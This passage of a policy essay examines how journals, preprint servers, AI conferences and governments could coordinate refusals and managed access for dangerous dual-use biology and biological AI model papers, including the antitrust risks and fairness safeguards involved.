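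According to *Duplicate submissions*, Rockefeller University Press's guide for its staff, the submission system automatically sends data on each new manuscript to the Hub, which compares them with the manuscripts that other participating publishers are considering. If two match, both publishers receive an alert, and the Press puts the paper on hold while its staff investigate. The Hub at first compared only details such as titles and abstracts. *A community-driven boost for research integrity* (Cafolla, 2024) describes its move to Elsevier software that compares full texts, which makes it much harder to disguise a paper by changing its title.

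But the duplicate check can't catch a refused paper, because the Hub removes a manuscript from the comparison once the journal accepts or rejects it or the authors withdraw it. Authors who wait for a refusal before submitting elsewhere, as publishing rules require, will never trigger an alert.

Publishers could change this by keeping an entry only when they refuse a paper on security grounds. They would also have to tell one another more. When a publisher labels a duplicate as a suspected paper-mill product, the label is visible only to that publisher and STM. The other publisher learns only that someone has confirmed the duplicate. An editor who received such a brief notice about a security concern would not know what to look for.

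There would be few entries. The American Society for Microbiology's 11 journals had six papers of concern among about 16,000. At that rate, the Hub's 200,000 papers a month would include 75, but the true figure would be far lower because most of those papers don't involve microbes. The Hub already intercepts about 1,000 suspected paper-mill submissions a month. Experienced staff could therefore handle every security entry personally.

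A record would help most when the next editor would otherwise miss the hazard. Suppose each editor notices a well-hidden hazard half the time and, after noticing it, refuses the paper nine times out of ten. Each then refuses 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of such papers. If authors try two more journals after a security refusal, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.45² = 80%. If the record ensures that both editors notice the hazard, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The record would not have this effect on an editor who already saw the hazard and disagreed about its importance. But it could reduce competitive pressure, because a publisher has less reason to fear losing a paper to rivals if it knows they have already refused it.

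#### Would the record itself be a hazard?

A database of papers that editors considered too dangerous to print would show an attacker which papers to look for. Staff at dozens of publishers would have access to it, and a single hacked account might expose everything. This is a serious argument against storing the papers, or even their titles and the reasons for refusal, in one place.

The Hub could recognise a paper without storing it. Software can convert a passage into a short code, or fingerprint, from which nobody can practically recover the passage. Smith and Sandbrink mention a related device, the checksum, as a way to help verify research whose data must stay private. A checksum of a whole manuscript would no longer match if the authors moved one comma, so the Hub would have to store fingerprints of many overlapping passages. Each entry could consist of these fingerprints, a date and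 a contact at the journal that refused the paper. When a new submission matched, editors at the two journals would speak directly, and the details of the hazard would stay with people who had already read the manuscript.

Authors could evade passage matching by rewriting the paper thoroughly, which a chatbot can now do in minutes. The Hub could make evasion harder by looking for similar meaning instead, but it would then have to store more information about what each paper says, which would make the record less safe to keep. Passage matching seems the better place to start, because most authors whose papers are refused believe in their work and don't want to hide its history.

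The Hub would also miss journals that don't belong to it. STM members can join automatically, while others must show that they meet standards of publishing ethics. Every participant signs a legal agreement and pays a fee based on its number of submissions. A careless or very small journal is therefore unlikely to be in the Hub. Members would still make their own decisions after an alert. AIP Publishing describes the Hub's tools as "used independently by participating publishers", and this independence also matters for competition law.

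A reader commenting on van Rossum's article asked that anyone on a list of offenders be told and given a chance to disagree. Researchers whose paper was refused have not broken any rules, so they have at least as good a claim to see their entry and respond to it.

### An agreement among preprint servers

Closing the preprint route would require agreement from far fewer organisations. Smith and Sandbrink named five major servers: bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv, OSF Preprints and Preprints.org. They suggested that if one server flagged a paper as potentially concerning, the others could agree not to post it until it had been through appropriate peer review. Since openRxiv runs both bioRxiv and medRxiv, only four organisations would need to agree.

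When Smith and Sandbrink checked the servers' public rules in 2022, bioRxiv and medRxiv both said that they screened for dangerous material. arXiv's account of its moderation did not mention security or dual use, although arXiv accepts quantitative biology and is where AI researchers usually post. In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Requiring the same of papers that another server has flagged would be a smaller step, provided that the servers could recognise the same manuscript, which they could do with the fingerprints described above.

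Such an agreement gives every server a veto, and in the earlier example of 20 outlets, vetoes blocked most of the useful papers. The risk is much smaller here because authors normally post to one server, and only a server that receives a paper can flag it. If each server wrongly flagged 2% of harmless papers on sensitive subjects, about 2% of those papers would be delayed until after peer review.

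Even a short wait could do harm during an epidemic. Before COVID-19, medRxiv declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Once the pandemic began, it accepted studies of the new virus because other scientists needed the results quickly. The servers could write an exception for active outbreaks into their agreement.

The phrase "appropriate peer review" needs a definition. If acceptance by any journal is enough, a paper could get onto all five servers through a journal that never considers misuse. The servers could instead ask for evidence that someone had reviewed the security risk, such as the completed declaration and the editor's response to it.

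Authors could still post on a smaller server or their own website. Smith and Sandbrink point out that authors gain little by choosing one server over another, so a strict server can't rely on prestige to keep them. They suggest that funders and universities encourage or require researchers to use servers with adequate screening. That would work well for a university group with a grant but poorly for a private company.

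### Conditions set by indexes and editors' bodies

Indexes such as Web of Science, Scopus and MEDLINE choose which journals to cover, and they could require every life-science journal to have a policy on dual-use research and a named person who handles concerns. Most journals will never send anyone to a meeting about biosecurity, but many editors care a great deal about staying indexed, because many universities count only indexed articles when they hire and promote. A handful of organisations could therefore change the rules for thousands of journals, including small ones that authors might try after several refusals.

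Indexes do use this power. When the biology journal eLife stopped accepting or rejecting the papers it reviewed, Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, would no longer index all of its content, and eLife lost its impact factor. Many scientists thought eLife's experiment was worthwhile, so a drawback of this approach is that an index can impose a contested view of good publishing on journals that have thought carefully and disagree.

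Editors' bodies have less power but more goodwill. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, has 106 publisher members, compared with 49 organisations in the Integrity Hub, according to a report summarised by Knowledgespeak. COPE already has guidelines on how editors-in-chief can share information about suspected misconduct. It could write similar guidelines for security concerns, so that an editor who wanted to warn a colleague would have a procedure to follow.

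A required policy may go unread. Two transplant journals had explicit rules against research on prisoners' organs and published it anyway. An indexing service could ask how many papers a journal sent for security review in the past year, but a journal that sent none may have received none that needed it. The service would learn more by describing an invented manuscript and asking the editor what they would do. This would also give editors practice, which they rarely get from real submissions. Small journals could reasonably reply that they have no expert to call, so a service that set such a requirement ought to help them find one.

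### Common rules with AI conferences

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR could add biological misuse to the problems that their reviewers flag, use the same author declaration as the journals, and check the shared record. The organisers change each year, so the conferences' boards would have to adopt these rules to make them last. Journals would benefit too, because a conference that refused a paper on security grounds could record the refusal for the next journal to see.

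A conference could use a factual question in its submission form, such as whether a model was trained on viruses that infect people, to identify papers for specialists to read. If the answer were yes for 1% of ICLR's roughly 19,500 submissions in 2026, that would be 195 papers. At five papers each, the most that NeurIPS gives an ethics reviewer, reading them would take 39 people. A conference that recruits thousands of reviewers could manage that, though biosecurity specialists are scarcer than machine-learning ones.

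ICLR makes submissions public, so the check would have to come very early there. If a reviewer objected a month later, anyone could already have read the paper. The organisers could hold back the few papers whose authors had answered yes until a specialist had looked at them.

Some machine-learning researchers would see these rules as a burden on general-purpose methods only remotely connected to weapons. A question about training data would not burden most of them, since someone with a faster way to train any model could truthfully answer no. But it would miss a group that submitted a general method to a conference and released the version trained on viruses separately. The three conferences' rules also would not bind smaller meetings or companies that announce models on their own websites.

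### Managed access and the Paraphrase Project

The designs described so far make it harder for authors to publish a refused paper elsewhere. Managed access makes them less likely to look for another journal, because their chosen journal can still publish the article. The 2012 bird-flu compromise failed because nobody had a workable way to give the withheld details to genuine researchers, but in 2025 Science published a paper that had one.

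The paper came from Microsoft's Paraphrase Project. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA-synthesis companies' order-screening software often failed to recognise them. *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that when they brought an early paper to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably should not distribute it.

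In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes the next two years. The team worked in confidence with synthesis companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to test and repair the screening software, and published only after the repairs were in wide use. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists contributors from four synthesis and screening companies, among other organisations. The team then asked government agencies and biosecurity specialists what it should make public. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others wanted restraint.

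According to The Tech, Science rejected the team's first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The editors wanted more detail and the authors were reluctant to give it, which is nearly the opposite of a security refusal. Horvitz then arranged for a nonprofit to hold the sensitive material and decide who could see it. Science accepted this arrangement and published the paper on 2 October 2025.

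The nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), asks researchers who want the material who they are, where they work and how they plan to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. IBBIS keeps the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to what they receive, including a promise not to pass it on. The arrangement also includes procedures for releasing material once the risk has subsided and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

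Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. An endowment that earns 4% a year after inflation has to be 25 times the annual cost, so if these cost $20,000 a year, the donor would have to give $500,000. Microsoft can afford that for one paper, but few university groups could. A custodian shared by many journals would be much cheaper per paper, because it would need only one committee and one secure system.

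Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information, and hopes others will copy it. No later journal paper seems to have used the same arrangement with IBBIS. The research organisation Epoch AI used a simpler method in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. It published a database of 1,196 models without the information about their safeguards, and invited people with a legitimate interest to request that information by email. Epoch needed no endowment, but it has to judge the requests itself.

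#### Why authors might accept it

In the earlier example, managed access cut a paper's value in the best journal from 10 to 6, so its authors preferred the next journal, which was worth 8. If a custodian handled the requests, and readers could cite the restricted dataset as well as the article, managed access might reduce the value only to 9. The authors would then stay with the best journal even without any agreement among journals. Smith and Sandbrink similarly argue that authors can get credit for data that a repository does not release, because the repository can publish a permanent, citable description of the data.

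The Paraphrase team needed no such persuasion because they wanted the restrictions. They also had a working relationship with the custodian, IBBIS, where one of the project's contributors works. The case shows that an editor and willing authors can agree on terms that protect sensitive material and still let qualified scientists check the work, though a less willing group might have refused those terms.

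Weights are also harder to restrict than a dataset that few people need. Suppose a custodian lets 200 vetted scientists download a model, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it through carelessness or theft. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. For a dangerous model, the custodian could instead keep the weights and let approved users run it remotely. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes secure systems for health records that work this way. Researchers bring their code to the data and can take out only results that someone has checked. Training large AI models in such a system would need far more computing power than most health research does.

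#### Delays, unfairness and false claims

Managed access can be slow, which would drive authors and readers away. Scientists who want human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health sometimes wait months for a committee's decision and have little chance to appeal. In June 2026 PhysioNet, a medical data repository, warned users in *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) to expect long waits after staffing changes in the group that runs it. A fixed deadline, an independent appeal and money for more than one or two reviewers would solve much of this.

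Restricting access to data and code can also be unfair. A committee that trusts applicants from famous universities will turn away good scientists elsewhere, including some in countries where outbreaks are most likely to begin. Smith and Sandbrink recognise this problem and suggest that security experts work out practical criteria with lawyers, social scientists and biologists. They also warn that researchers with poor or fabricated data might invent a security concern to avoid scrutiny. Letting peer reviewers see everything would make that difficult. Authors could also give readers artificial data with the same structure, or a harmless part of the real data, so that they could at least test the code.

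### The 2026 proposals for restricted data and models

A journal could offer managed access much more easily if a public system for it already existed. In 2026 several groups proposed such systems, mostly for the United States.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data that could teach an AI model what makes a pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form. Between these levels, controls tighten from basic managed access to identity checks and approval of each use. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded researchers. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a set deadline.

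For editors, the main attraction is that somebody would have classified the data long before the manuscript arrived. An editor could ask for the data's level instead of guessing at the risk, and every other editor would get the same answer. Rival journals would then follow one rule without having to negotiate it. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers currently have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some make their best guess.

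The rules would apply only to new data, so our imagined group, which trained its model on genome sequences that anyone can already download, would have nothing to classify. According to the proposal, other leading countries would also have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could work where the rules were loosest.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines whether these levels would have restricted access to urgent research early in the pandemic, such as studies of how mutations helped the virus enter cells or escape antibodies. To avoid this, the proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This is reasonable if officials act within days, but they would first have to recognise the outbreak. In its earliest weeks, the people who most need the data may be those trying to work out whether there is an outbreak.

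The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US nonprofit, wants Congress to fund a pilot system for managed access to biological data. EBRC (2026) also recommends a single data-use agreement, so scientists would not have to negotiate different terms with each agency. In a longer memo, EBRC notes that the US programme for dangerous pathogens controls who may possess them but not who may see their genetic sequences.

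For models, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) bases the level of access on a tool's risk and on what the developer can verify about the user. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. NTI plans to define risk tiers for models and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access with partners. If the platform works, a journal could send authors there instead of asking them to build their own.

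All these systems would operate alongside much open-source software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Riskier tools were no less accessible than safer ones. Restricting another model helps only if that model can do something dangerous that the open ones can't.

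### One paper's route through every design

Suppose all these designs are in force, and the imagined university group has finished its genome model but released nothing. The group reports on the common declaration that it trained the model on viruses that infect people. The first journal orders a security review, and the reviewers conclude that the weights could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The editor offers to publish the findings if a custodian holds the weights. The group has promised its funder an open model, so it declines, and the editor refuses the paper.

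The publisher's system doesn't offer to transfer the paper, and if the group submits it to a sister journal, the security review goes with the manuscript. A competing journal that belongs to the Hub gets an alert and calls the first editor. That journal may also refuse the paper, but its own experts may decide that open models can already do everything the paper's model can. The paper could then appear in a good journal after two careful reviews, and the first editor might well have been wrong to refuse it.

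If the competitor also refuses, the group can try bioRxiv. A screener there flags the paper, and the other large servers hold it until a journal has reviewed the risk. If the group tries an AI conference, the organisers send the manuscript to a specialist before making it public, because of the group's answer about viruses. The group could cut the section on viruses and submit the rest as a paper on modelling long sequences. The conference might reasonably accept that version, as long as the group didn't release the original weights with it.

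A journal outside the Hub would receive no alert. If an index requires the journal to have a policy, its editor may still ask the right questions, but the editor of an unindexed journal might not ask any. Publishing there would bring the group little prestige, and a funder that counts only indexed articles might not recognise the paper.

None of these designs would prevent the group from putting the manuscript on its own website and the weights on Hugging Face on the day of the first refusal. Journals could discourage this by declining any paper that its authors post in full after a security refusal, much as the orthopaedic journals declined papers already posted as preprints. That might lead a group that still hoped for a well-known journal to accept managed access instead, but it would not deter a company that only wanted people to use its model.

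## Would joint refusal be lawful and fair?

A journal acting alone can refuse a paper for almost any reason. When competing publishers agree to refuse one, competition law applies, because their agreement deprives the authors of the competing offers that the law protects. Publishers could probably adopt common security criteria lawfully, but a joint decision not to publish a particular paper is much riskier legally and harder to defend as fair.

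### When is a joint refusal an illegal boycott?

The main US law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. A court first asks whether the companies made an agreement or merely behaved alike. If they agreed, it asks whether the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. Some agreements, such as those that fix prices, are illegal "per se", so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

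Boycotts can fall into either group. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and it rejected their defense that the copying was wrongful. In two cases in the 1980s the Court narrowed the automatic ban, which now applies mainly when firms with market power cut off suppliers or customers to stop them from dealing with a competitor.

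A court would probably weigh the benefits of a joint refusal to publish a dangerous paper, because the publishers are not trying to damage a rival journal. Their legal position would be weaker if they also punished authors for going elsewhere. A journal can decide alone to decline papers that authors post in full after a refusal on security grounds, but a joint rule to do so would look more like a traditional boycott.

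Under the rule of reason, authors would have to show harm to competition in general as well as to themselves. That would be difficult if publishers refused only a handful of papers a year. But the publishers might not be able to use their best argument, that refusal protects the public. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger enforcement, cites a 1978 case about a society of engineers whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. The engineers argued that bidding would lead to inferior work and harm the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act assumes that competition serves the public. A court that followed this reasoning closely might count only benefits to competition, which would exclude preventing an outbreak.

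Other courts have been more open to considering social benefits. In 1993 an appeals court reviewed an agreement among leading universities on financial aid for students admitted by more than one of them. It told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement helped poorer students attend. In 2021, however, the Supreme Court decided that the educational aims of college sport did not justify relaxing the usual test. Publishers therefore can't be sure how much weight a US court would give to security.

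European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some whose benefits reach consumers and could not be achieved with a milder restriction. Publishers that share only criteria would find it easier to show that they meet these conditions than publishers that share decisions.

### The case against six publishers

In September 2024 Lucina Uddin, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, sued six large publishers and their trade association, STM, which runs the Integrity Hub. Three other academics later joined the suit. They object to three rules they say are in STM's ethical principles: reviewers work unpaid, authors submit to one journal at a time, and manuscripts stay confidential during review. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, describes each rule in *Academic Journal Publishers Antitrust Litigation* as an agreement that is illegal per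 se.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Sherman Antitrust Violation* (2026) compares the one-journal rule with the practice of law journals. Legal scholars typically submit an article to several journals at once and can use one acceptance to seek a better offer. This shows that scholarly publishing can work without the rule. But students edit most American law journals, so duplicate submissions take up less of specialists' time than they would in biology.

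On 30 January 2026 Judge Hector Gonzalez dismissed the case. According to Higher Ed Dive, he found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly presented STM's principles as direct evidence of a conspiracy. Reading them as anything but guidance on good practice would require "a significant inferential leap". He also ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction over several foreign defendants. The dismissal was "with prejudice", as Cravath's *Elsevier Wins Dismissal with Prejudice of Putative Antitrust Class Action* (2026) notes, so the plaintiffs cannot simply file the same claim again.

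They appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, where in June 2026 the American Antitrust Institute filed a brief supporting them. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

No court has yet decided whether the one-journal rule is lawful, because the judge found no agreement and so did not consider whether the rule was reasonable. The appeal is largely about whether ethical guidance can amount to an agreement. The American Antitrust Institute argues that it can, because publishers joining STM had to confirm that they followed its principles "or equivalent principles". It cites the same appeals court's earlier decision on a policy of FIFA, football's world governing body. FIFA called the policy a sporting principle, but the court treated it as direct evidence of an agreement because FIFA's members had promised to obey its rules.

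The publishers' confirmation to STM is good evidence for the plaintiffs, though the word "equivalent" suggests that publishers kept some choice. Even if the appeals court finds a plausible agreement, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that it restrains trade unreasonably. If they win and simultaneous submission becomes normal, refusing a paper on security grounds will no longer delay its publication much.

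### Shared criteria and shared decisions

The dismissal is encouraging for publishers who want common security criteria. They could publish the criteria as guidance, let each editor decide separately, and impose no penalty on a journal that prints a paper another has refused. The editors' statement of 2003 worked much like this. If the appeals court accepts the argument about FIFA, publishers will no longer be able to defend the criteria just by calling them guidance, but they could still point out that their journals remain free to compete for every paper.

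A joint decision about a named paper is different because the publishers have plainly agreed. A court would go straight to asking whether the agreement was reasonable, and the authors could identify exactly what they had lost. If the authors won, US law would entitle them to three times their damages. That risk alone might keep a small society publisher from joining, even if it expected to win.

A shared record of security concerns carries an intermediate risk. The plaintiffs in Uddin's case already cite the Integrity Hub's duplicate checker as evidence that publishers enforce the one-journal rule together. If every member refused each paper in the record, authors could argue that an alert was really an instruction to refuse. Each journal should therefore write down its own reasons, and independent experts could explain the hazard so that competitors don't have to discuss the paper. Publishers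 would also need authors to consent to this sharing at submission, because journals promise to keep manuscripts confidential.

Competition law is thus most permissive toward coordination that helps editors notice a hazard and least permissive toward binding promises backed by penalties. Competing publishers may need such promises if each is tempted to take a landmark paper that the others refuse. Publishers could ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but private plaintiffs could still sue. Congress could offer firmer protection, as it did in 2006 when it let companies meet health officials to discuss countermeasures against biological threats without breaking antitrust law.

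### What governments can do

Governments can impose conditions on authors that apply wherever they publish. But US policy limits the use of such conditions. The Reagan administration's 1985 National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under it, Imperiale and Casadevall explain, the government should either leave such research open or classify it, with "nothing in between". The National Academies add that open release must still comply with the law, so statutes such as export control laws can create exceptions.

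The directive restrains federal agencies and does not require a journal to publish anything. An editor can ask authors to withhold a genetic sequence or a model's weights, but an agency that wants the same result is supposed to classify the work. Classification is seldom practical once a manuscript exists. The bird-flu researchers, for example, had worked in unclassified laboratories, and many people already knew what they had done. And the government can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it.

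Governments can also go to court, but an order against one publisher may leave others free to print the material. In 1979 a US judge temporarily barred The Progressive from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information.

#### Export controls

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. They can apply to an email as well as a shipment, so a scientist may need permission to send a manuscript to a foreign journal. The Dutch government insisted on this in the H5N1 case. Changing journals doesn't remove the requirement if the new editor is also abroad.

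Openly shared research is usually exempt from export controls, but withholding part of it can end the exemption, as happened with the bird-flu papers. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation also exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. These exemptions can favour full publication over managed access, because a custodian of sensitive data might need a licence to give a vetted foreign scientist something that the authors could lawfully have posted for everyone.

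A US rule issued in January 2025 created the same incentive for AI models. It would have required licences to export the weights of some of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted models whose weights were already public. The rule would not have covered the imagined group's genome model, because it applied only to models trained with far more computing power than today's biological models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

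China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data related to controlled items and applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide such data to foreigners. A Chinese author might therefore need a licence to submit a controlled method to a foreign journal, while an American colleague with the same method might not.

#### The US rules of 2026

The United States Government policy of July 2026 gives journals only short advice, but it also affects publication through its conditions on federal funding. Researchers who seek federal money for potential gain-of-function work must submit a plan for reducing the risks. The plan can include telling publishers about the research before submitting a manuscript. If the government funds the project after an independent review, the researchers must follow the approved plan, even if they switch journals.

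The policy also gives journals more reason to ask about risk. When an outlet advises authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, the authors are to describe their precautions, any limits their funder placed on sharing information, and the status of their institution's review. If every journal's form asked the same question about risk, a second editor would therefore learn much of what the first one knew. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must also avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy gives no detailed test for what does.

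Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. None of this helps much with an AI model built without laboratory work. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology instead of barring funding for it.

Federal strategy still generally favours open research. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for stronger research security but praises an earlier directive meant to keep research open. It also promises to update export controls as technology changes and to remove outdated ones. Controls on biological models could follow, but they would bind only people and companies within American jurisdiction, so an author elsewhere could publish the same method.

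### Who would bear the cost?

Four of the publishers in Uddin's suit have their headquarters in Europe and two in the United States. If they refused papers together, a few Western companies would decide what scientists everywhere could publish in many leading journals. The usual reply, that an outbreak could harm people in every country wherever the paper came from, justifies taking the danger seriously but doesn't explain why these companies should be the judges. The National Academies quote a 2004 report on bioterrorism that concluded any security review would have to be acceptable to journals in the United States and abroad.

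Joint refusal would also harm some authors much more than others. A technology company can publish on its own website and still attract users and reporters. A scientist at a small university may need an article in an indexed journal to get promoted, and is less likely to know an editor or a biosecurity expert who can help answer an objection. Authors at Western institutions already have more success placing rejected papers. If large publishers offered smaller institutions free security advice before submission, authors could change a project or plan for managed access before their careers depended on one manuscript.

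Managed access raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide which scientists to trust. Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research*, an essay by a biosecurity intern, asks why an award-winning professor with a Harvard education should count as more trustworthy than a researcher with no major publications. Reputation is a poor guide. US investigators concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A custodian that instead required secure storage for the material would exclude good scientists whose universities could not afford it, unless it offered them remote access.

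Another objection is that vague criteria could suppress research needed for defence. Imperiale and Casadevall, who helped the US biosecurity board write its definition of dual-use research of concern, later judged that part of it did not work well in practice, because deciding what someone can "reasonably" anticipate requires a risk assessment that most scientists, reviewers and editors cannot make. They also cite surveys suggesting that the long dispute over risky experiments has led some trainees to avoid the field. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the new US funding rules will weaken outbreak preparations.

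Refusing a paper does less damage than refusing to fund the work, because the results still exist and the authors can share them privately. But scientists who expect every major publisher to refuse their results may never start the work. This would hurt vaccine and drug research most, since researchers often have to study what makes a pathogen dangerous before they can defend against it.

Finally, the authors might have no meaningful appeal. After an ordinary rejection, they can get a second opinion from another journal. If all the leading publishers follow the first decision, authors lose that option, and a private company owes them far less explanation than a court or government agency would.

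### Which safeguards would help?

Published criteria would reduce vagueness by letting authors see the rules before starting a project and argue that an editor had misapplied them. But a very detailed list could point an attacker towards useful experiments, and it could miss new threats. Imperiale and Casadevall note that few experts anticipated Zika's emergence as a pandemic threat, and that lists of dangerous agents seldom include fungi. Publishers could make their screening questions and some harmless examples public, and give authors any sensitive reasons for a refusal in confidence.

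The criteria should also include the purpose of the work. Imperiale and Casadevall propose judging risky experiments by the importance of the question they answer. If public health required knowing whether a wild virus could spread among mammals, they would accept a carefully contained experiment to find out, but they see no medical need to give HIV a new route of transmission. This approach would protect some defensive research, although experts can disagree about importance as much as about danger.

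Independent appeal would help correct mistaken refusals, which could be common even if editors are good judges. Suppose 1,000 papers raise security concerns, and 100 are too dangerous to publish while the other 900 are safe. If editors misjudge 5% of each group, they refuse 95 dangerous papers and 45 safe ones, so nearly a third of the 140 refusals are mistakes. If all the refused authors appeal to a panel that is equally accurate and errs independently, it restores about 43 of the safe papers and lets through about five dangerous ones. Whether the appeals are worthwhile depends on how much harm those five could do. The panel would help less if its members tended to make the same mistakes as the editors.

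An appeal could also reduce the legal risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut off a Texas broker's telephone connections without explaining why or giving the broker a hearing. The Court later made clear that the lack of a hearing does not by itself make a joint refusal illegal. Still, publishers who had explained their decision and listened to the authors would have a better defence.

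The July 2026 policy offers a partial model for such a panel. Under it, an independent federal body should complete most reviews of proposed research within 90 days, and universities must keep people with conflicts of interest off their own review committees. A publishers' panel would need both a deadline and a conflict rule. The chair of the horsepox paper's review knew its senior author well, and critics might have trusted the decision to publish more if an outsider had led the review.

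An expiry date would stop a temporary concern from becoming a permanent ban. In 2013, the Journal of Infectious Diseases used a condition instead of a date, promising to keep the sequence in the botulinum toxin paper confidential until an antidote was available. A condition suited that case better because nobody could know when an antidote would be ready. For an AI model, publishers could review the decision every six months and lift the restriction once open models could do the same things, but they would have to keep it for as long as the danger remained. An expiry date would do little for a doctoral student who needed to publish this year, unless the journal had already published the findings without the sensitive material.

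Including scientists from Africa, Asia and Latin America on a panel would address the complaint about Western control only if they had real power. They should help write the criteria as well as hear cases, and national academies could nominate them so that publishers don't just choose people who agree with them. Members would need protection from their own governments, some of which might use a security objection to block embarrassing news about an outbreak. Regional representation would not make a vague rule clearer, and a scientist from São Paulo cannot represent every poorly funded laboratory in Brazil.

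Outsiders would also need figures to tell whether the panel was fair. The National Academies found that nobody collected data across journals on papers that editors had refused or changed over dual-use concerns. Publishers could report, by region, how many papers they refused, how many authors appealed and how many won. Yearly figures on so few cases might identify a paper, so publishers could combine several years or let an independent auditor see the details.
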